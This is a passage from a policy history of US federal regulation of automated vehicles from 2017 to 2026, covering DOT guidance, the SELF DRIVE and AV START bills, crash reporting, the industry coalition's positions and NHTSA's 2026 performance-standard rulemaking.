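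DOT asked states not to enact the 12 safety elements, but it did offer legislatures a list of best practices, such as letting technology companies test on the same terms as carmakers. Korosec (2017), in *Trump Administration Introduces Industry-Friendly Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars*, reported that DOT was asking states to adopt its voluntary recommendations into law, which could mislead readers about the safety elements.

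### "Too important to delay"

The coalition welcomed the guidance. It cited the more than 35,000 road deaths in 2015 and said the technology's potential safety benefits were "too important to delay", according to IndustryWeek's *Trump Unveils Guidelines on Self-Driving Cars*. In the quoted statement, the coalition did not discuss the 12 elements or the change from submission to publication.

The number of road deaths shows how serious the problem is, but the number of deaths a delay would cause also depends on how much safer self-driving cars are and how quickly they replace other cars. Bainwol had shown the House subcommittee a Moody's forecast that self-driving cars would not be ubiquitous until 2055. A one-year delay at the start could still lead to more deaths if it pushed back the whole transition, but far fewer in that first year than the coalition's figure might suggest.

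John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog called the document "a roadmap that allows manufacturers to do whatever they want". He exaggerated, because the federal safety standards still applied and NHTSA could still order recalls. Jason Levine, director of the Center for Auto Safety, complained more narrowly in Insurance Journal's *Driverless Vehicle Makers Get to Steer Own Safety Oversight* (2017) that the administration was providing "no real guardrails". Two Democrats on the House committee, Frank Pallone and Jan Schakowsky, called the guidance a "step backwards".

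Consumer Reports' *CU comments to NHTSA on the 2017 guidance for automated driving systems* argued that nobody should be satisfied with self-driving cars that were only as safe as conventional ones, or marginally safer. The coalition's test for exemptions, by contrast, was equivalent safety, as in existing law. If the benefits were as large as the coalition expected, its members should have been able to meet a higher standard, though proving this before the cars were in wide use would have been difficult.

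NHTSA held a public meeting on the guidance on November 6. Ford and several safety groups were on the list of speakers, but nobody represented the coalition. By then one company had published a self-assessment, according to the meeting transcript, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017).

### The SELF DRIVE and AV START bills

On September 6, 2017, the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which combined many of the June proposals. It used a voice vote under a procedure that allows no floor amendments (Chiem, 2017, *3 Takeaways From The Self-Driving Car Bill*). The bill would have raised the exemption limit in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year and barred states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles.

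The House bill also contained a requirement that makes it less clearly a victory for the industry. NHTSA would have had two years to issue a rule requiring developers to submit safety assessments, and until it did, developers would have had to submit the letters described in its guidance. NHTSA could not have made testing or sale conditional on its review of the assessments. The House voted for this requirement six days before DOT stressed that the assessments were voluntary.

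The coalition welcomed the vote in a statement about the benefits of self-driving vehicles. The passage quoted in *Why Self-Driving Car Companies Are Cheering Congress Today* (Korosec, 2017) did not mention the compulsory assessment. Consumer Watchdog said the bill would "leave a wild west without adequate safety protections for consumers".

A week later the coalition sent the Senate a written statement, printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Transportation Innovation* (2019). The coalition repeated its requests about state law and exemptions, and endorsed binding standards more clearly than before. It described larger exemptions as a short-term measure while long rulemakings were completed, "not a replacement for industry-wide standards." It also wanted the Senate bill to match Vision for Safety 2.0, particularly in the categories of safety processes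 that companies should consider, and did not object to putting those categories in a statute.

In the statement, the coalition also asked Congress to treat trucks like cars. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving business, and Uber were working on self-driving trucks. The House bill excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and Senator Gary Peters of Michigan thought trucks raised separate questions, including the loss of drivers' jobs. The coalition replied that NHTSA's authority covered vehicles of every weight and that a separate track for trucks would cause confusion.

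Peters and John Thune of South Dakota introduced the Senate bill, AV START, on September 28, according to *Thune Introduces Bipartisan Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2017). The bill excluded heavy trucks and would have required manufacturers to file safety evaluation reports. The Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on October 4, according to *Senate Committee Advances Self-Driving Bill* (Automotive Fleet, 2017).

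The bill then stalled. In March 2018, business and other groups sent the Senate's leaders a joint letter, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018), urging them to pass it. Nine days later Dianne Feinstein, Tom Udall and other senators called for stronger safety measures, and within the week an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In July, 65 consumer and street-safety groups demanded that Congress add safety standards before enacting the bill. According to Streetsblog's *Senators Want to Sneak Safety Exemptions for Self-Driving Cars Into Law* (2018), their main objection was that the bill would override state and local safety rules without setting federal ones, although it would let DOT write some. The Senate never voted on AV START, and both bills died when that Congress ended in January 2019.

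Because Congress did not pass a law to replace the guidance, the coalition did not get the preemption or the larger exemptions it wanted, and its critics did not get compulsory assessments. Guidance remained the main federal policy on self-driving cars largely for the same reason, and not because the coalition had argued against legislation.

### AV 3.0 and the petition for mandatory assessments

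DOT published AV 3.0 in October 2018. It added to Vision for Safety 2.0 without replacing it, so the 12 elements and the voluntary self-assessment remained in place. The main change was that AV 3.0 covered the whole department, including the agencies responsible for trucks, public transit, railroads and highways.

DOT also said that it would interpret and adapt its definitions of "driver" and "operator" to include an automated system. NHTSA had accepted a version of this interpretation for Google's car in 2016, but for trucks it reversed the position in Vision for Safety 2.0, which had said that a trained commercial driver must be behind the wheel at all times unless the company had a waiver or exemption. Under AV 3.0, the federal truck safety agency would no longer assume that the driver was human or even on board.

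AV 3.0 announced plans to revise safety standards that stood in the way of automated vehicles, and it defended self-certification over the European system, in which regulators approve vehicles before sale. These positions were close to what the coalition had asked for since 2016. But the existing standards applied until they were revised, so a car without a brake pedal still needed an exemption.

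The coalition's response to AV 3.0 is not known. DOT's web page of reactions to the document includes nothing from the coalition, and no public statement has been found elsewhere. The coalition may have filed comments in the document's docket, DOT-OST-2018-0149.

In 2018 the Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA to use its rulemaking power to make the safety assessments mandatory. This would have let the agency act against a company that disclosed nothing, although a duty to report does not by itself set a minimum level of safety. The idea had support beyond the industry's critics, as the House had approved mandatory assessments in 2017 in a bill that the coalition welcomed.

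## AV 4.0 and the later call for a national rule

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber and Volvo, which had built the car, were both founding members of the coalition. Uber's software was driving, and a human safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules, concluded in November 2019 that the safety driver's distraction was the main cause. It also criticized how Uber had assessed risks and supervised its safety drivers.

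The board also blamed the government, saying DOT had failed to lead and had put the technology's progress ahead of saving lives, according to the Associated Press' *New U.S. plan keeps autonomous vehicle standards voluntary* (2020). It recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit the safety reports that were still voluntary, then check that each company's plans included safeguards to keep safety drivers attentive.

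The NTSB counted only 16 companies that had filed a report, out of about 80 testing self-driving vehicles. The prospect of publicity, which Strickland had raised in 2016, evidently did not persuade most companies to file. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also doubted that the filed reports were reliable. He told senators that manufacturers would not be objective about their own assessments and that there needed to be "a federal look". NHTSA's acting head, James Owens, promised only to review the recommendations.

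The crash partly supported the coalition's case for full automation, since Strickland had long argued that people could not be relied on to supervise a machine. But to reach full automation, the coalition's members had to test unfinished software with people supervising it, and no federal rule specified how they should do this. It is not clear whether the coalition responded publicly to the crash or to the board's recommendations.

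### Ten principles and no new duties

Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao announced AV 4.0 on January 8, 2020, less than two months after the board's criticism. The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) had written the three earlier documents alone, but it produced this one with the White House. DOT's *Trump Administration Releases “Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies”* (2020) described AV 4.0 as unifying the work of 38 federal departments, agencies, commissions and executive offices.

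The policy itself took up only the first five pages, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administration Releases AV 4.0 Document*. Most of the rest was an inventory of what the 38 bodies were doing. The Postal Service, for example, had tested a self-driving truck between Dallas and Phoenix. The policy consisted of ten principles in three groups:

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Protect users and communities | Safety; security and cybersecurity; privacy and data security; mobility and accessibility |
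| Promote efficient markets | Neutrality between technologies; protection of American innovation; modern regulations |
| Facilitate coordinated efforts | Consistent standards and policies; a consistent federal approach; better effects on the transportation system as a whole |

The principles described what the government would do and imposed no new duties on companies. Under "safety", for example, the administration promised to enforce existing laws against deceptive claims about what automated vehicles could do. The Eno Center thought this was mostly a reference to Tesla, a company the coalition had also distanced itself from. Privacy, which DOT had dropped from the safety self-assessment in 2017, returned as a principle, but companies were not asked to report on it.

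For technical requirements, the administration relied on "voluntary consensus standards". Organizations such as SAE International develop these with the industry's participation, and companies need not follow them unless a law or contract requires it. The Eno Center contrasted them with compulsory federal safety standards and noted that AV 4.0's summary of NHTSA's work emphasized research over regulation. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told the Associated Press that AV 4.0 was a "regurgitation" of voluntary standards that had not held the industry accountable. Her group wanted the government to set minimum standards, as it had for seat belts, and let companies exceed them.

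Companies hoping for uniform national rules also had reason to be disappointed. The administration said it would promote consistency among state and local laws, but AV 4.0 was a statement of principles and could not override them. It did not ask Congress for legislation, although DOT usually held that nothing else could provide as much certainty as a law. The self-driving bills of 2017 had failed to become law, and no successor was advancing. The administration did promise to modernize or eliminate outdated regulations, which matched the coalition's request to amend standards written for human drivers, but AV 4.0 itself did not amend any of those standards.

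No coalition statement on AV 4.0 is known. The coalition may have filed comments in the document's docket, DOT-OST-2019-0179, or its counsel, Ariel Wolf, may have discussed AV 4.0 around the time of a House hearing on automated vehicles on February 11, 2020. For now, the coalition's earlier requests are the only guide to its likely view of the document.

### Crash reports become compulsory

In December 2020 NHTSA took a first formal step towards a rule for driving software by publishing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask questions before it proposes a rule. NHTSA asked how it might assess the way an automated driving system senses its surroundings, recognizes what is there, plans a course and controls the vehicle. The coalition joined other groups in a letter asking for more time to comment, but its view of the substance of the notice is not clear. More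 than four years later, NHTSA had not proposed a rule.

In 2021 the agency imposed a binding duty more quickly by issuing a standing general order, an enforcement tool that requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems. Until then it had learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to tell it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

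The Trump administration kept the order but narrowed it in April 2025. For example, companies no longer had to file a monthly report when they had no crashes, and several companies no longer each had to report the same crash. From June through December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. These totals do not show which technology is safer, because they do not account for how far the vehicles drove. But NHTSA said that its contacts with companies about the reports had helped to open seven investigations and had prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The voluntary assessments are not known to have had a similar effect.

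The coalition became the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) in 2022. By February 2026 it listed 33 members, including all five founders, counting Waymo as Google's successor. General Motors, Honda and several developers of self-driving trucks had joined, but Tesla was not listed. The association still focused only on vehicles at SAE Levels 4 and 5.

AVIA published a federal policy framework in 2023 and another in January 2025. In *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*, AVIA's chief executive, Farrah (2025), presented the later framework as a national strategy and wrote that the industry "needs federal action and the moment is now".

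### The letter of March 2025

On March 17, 2025, AVIA and 13 other organizations wrote to the new Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, in a letter posted by the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025). The signatories included carmakers' and truckers' associations and groups representing blind and disabled people. They asked for "one national performance-based framework", meaning one that specifies how well a vehicle must perform rather than how a company must design it. They wanted NHTSA to build on the 2020 notice and propose a rule creating this framework "as urgently as possible".

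The letter clearly asked for binding regulation. In 2017 the coalition had endorsed industry-wide standards in principle but had not pressed NHTSA to start writing them. But the letter did not say how safely a vehicle should have to drive or how NHTSA should test it.

The signatories were more specific about who should regulate, and wanted NHTSA to be the sole regulator of the "hardware, software and operation" of automated driving systems in passenger vehicles. In 2017 Strickland had asked for exclusive federal authority over safety, performance and design. "Operation" could go beyond that to include matters such as where and when a vehicle may drive, which the states have traditionally regulated.

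The letter also said that NHTSA should have exclusive authority to "test, approve, and oversee" the technology. Read literally, this would reverse Strickland's 2016 opposition to pre-market approval. The wording was probably just loose, because the same sentence referred to enforcement through the federal safety standards, which rely on self-certification. In that passage, the signatories mainly wanted to exclude other regulators.

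The signatories also asked NHTSA to issue an interpretation, and then a rule, stating that a Level 4 or 5 vehicle built only for automated driving needs no manual controls. Under their proposal, passengers would not need a driver's license. For trucks, they wanted the federal truck safety agency to write into its regulations DOT's position in AV 3.0 that no human driver has to be on board.

AVIA made a similar case to the Senate in February 2026. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, said that the industry had grown without a federal policy framework and that continued inaction would leave the states "at the forefront" of regulation. Farrah said the framework should answer "key questions on AV design, construction, and performance", and warned that China would benefit from the lack of one. The warning about China was less prominent in the coalition's 2016 and 2017 statements, which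 focused on road deaths and conflicting state laws.

The safety evidence was much better by then. In 2017 Strickland had relied on the share of crashes involving human error. Farrah could cite AVIA's own report on robotaxis, in which Waymo's cars in San Francisco had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, 89 percent fewer than the 8.04 for human-driven vehicles on surface streets. Farrah also supported the industry's safety record with crash reports that NHTSA's order had made compulsory.

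The figures support Strickland's claim that deployment would produce the data regulators needed. But they describe one company in one city, while a federal standard would apply to every developer. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into another AVIA member, Avride, in May 2026 after crashes in Texas that raised doubts about how its software changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and obstacles. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A company's cars can have a low average crash rate and still behave dangerously in particular situations, which is one reason to test those situations directly.

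### NHTSA begins writing a standard

The second Trump administration announced a new framework for automated vehicles in April 2025, but for nearly a year its main actions were to narrow the crash-reporting order and make exemptions easier to obtain. On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting a rulemaking on the performance of automated driving systems, which it expects to produce one or more federal safety standards.

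NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in an interview published as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency would first ask for public comment, then identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. A manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passed. Morrison hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

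The plan does not resolve Strickland's 2016 objection that no test could cover every situation a driver encounters. But a standard could still keep a car that fails to stop for a school bus off the market. NHTSA would also have to prevent developers from training their software just to pass the tests.

The schedule is ambitious compared with NHTSA's earlier rulemakings. On July 30, 2026, the agency announced a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. If the project takes the full three years, it will end about six months after the president's term. In that case, NHTSA would have to finish the rule without the project's final results or miss Morrison's target. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety warned that the project should not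 replace binding requirements.

A January 2025 executive order may complicate matters further, because it requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. NHTSA can count the 14 deregulatory rules it published on a single day in June 2026 toward that requirement.

In the same month, on June 26, NHTSA withdrew a voluntary alternative called AV STEP, which the Biden administration had proposed in its final days. The program would have let companies choose to submit to closer federal oversight. NHTSA cited industry comments that suggested few companies would join, and safety advocates' concern that a voluntary program would not be comprehensive enough. These comments suggest that by 2026 neither the industry nor safety advocates expected much from another voluntary scheme. They do not show that companies preferred a rule, since companies could also have stayed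 out because they disliked the oversight.

The United States also voted that June for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving. The regulation covers a manufacturer's safety management and its monitoring of vehicles after sale. It also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Inside Global Tech noted that the regulation would have no legal force in the United States until NHTSA adopted it by rulemaking.

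NHTSA has moved faster on old requirements that assume a human driver. Between March and June 2026 it proposed changes to five standards for vehicles without manual controls:

| Federal safety standard | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| No. 102, transmission | No display of the gear position |
| Nos. 103 and 104, windshields | No requirements for defrosting, wiping and washing |
| No. 110, tires | The information placard goes on the left side, since there is no "driver's side" |
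| No. 135, brakes | No hand or foot control, but the same stopping distances |

The brake proposal would remove the most obvious obstacle NHTSA had identified for Google's car in 2016. The agency also said in the proposal that whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment is "an independent question" about the driving system. A driverless car could therefore meet the revised brake standard and still fail to stop for a pedestrian.

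Until NHTSA completes the changes, companies with unconventional vehicles still need exemptions. On July 30 it granted one to Zoox, an AVIA member whose robotaxi has no manual controls, for 2,500 vehicles over two years. Congress had not raised the limit, as the coalition had asked it to do in 2016. But NHTSA now supervises exempted vehicles through an "operational authorization" with terms suited to what the system can currently do, and it can expand or tighten those terms as the system develops. It therefore requires, for exempted vehicles, something close to the continuing permission that the coalition opposed for the industry as a whole.

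The technical guidance for developers still dated from 2017, and NHTSA said it was preparing an update. In September 2026, NACTO, an association of city transportation agencies, asked NHTSA to cover the trouble emergency crews have moving driverless cars away from a scene (*A national AV framework must address the needs of cities*, 2026). The same month, DOT issued a national strategy for 2026 to 2030. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, called it "AV 5.0" and noted that it created no new binding obligations. But unlike AV 4.0, the strategy included a promise of "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to DOT's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

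### The bills of 2026 and the duties AVIA supports

Representatives Robert Latta and Debbie Dingell drafted a new SELF DRIVE Act for a House hearing in January 2026. AVIA supported it, according to Transportation Today's *Legislation introduced to safeguard autonomous vehicles*. The bill would override state and local bans on autonomous passenger vehicles and let companies remove manual controls.

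In return, manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This safety case would be less public than the one Bryant Walker Smith proposed in 2016. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told the January hearing that the draft did not require companies to routinely submit their safety cases to DOT or NHTSA, Smart Cities Dive reported. NHTSA might therefore read a safety case only after something had gone wrong, whereas the 2016 policy asked for a letter before testing began.

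Descriptions of the bill differ on whether it would also lead to a performance standard. Inside Global Tech wrote that the bill directs NHTSA to develop regulations specific to autonomous vehicle safety. The Eno Center for Transportation described the bill's approach as a safety case led by the manufacturer rather than a standard set by the government. Both descriptions can be right if the regulations mainly specify what a safety case must contain.

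The House Transportation Committee left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the BUILD America 250 Act, the large transportation bill it approved in May. The bill does cover self-driving trucks, and would require a safety case, incident reports, and a human aboard driverless school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. It would also let the federal truck safety agency override some stricter state laws. Farrah, in *BUILD America 250 Act*, welcomed the committee's vote but acknowledged that the bill had "a long road to the president's desk". Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that in mid-November petitioners were still urging House Democrats to abandon the bill.

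AVIA's acceptance of particular duties has to be inferred largely from its support for these bills, and supporting a bill does not mean endorsing every clause. Its clearest commitment is to the principle of a federal performance rule, the one duty in this table whose content nobody has yet settled:

| Duty | Legal status in late 2026 | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|
| Report crashes to NHTSA | Binding since 2021; NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation | AVIA cites the data as evidence of safety |
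| Obey the terms of an exemption | Binding on companies that receive one | Zoox applied for an exemption on these terms |
| Meet a performance standard for driving software | No standard yet; rulemaking began in March 2026 | AVIA and 13 other groups asked for a rule but proposed no minimum level |
| Prepare a safety case | Not required by federal law; included in both House bills | AVIA supports the SELF DRIVE Act, and its chief executive welcomed the trucking bill |
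| Keep a human aboard driverless school buses and hazardous loads | Proposed in the trucking bill | The industry has largely supported the bill as a whole |
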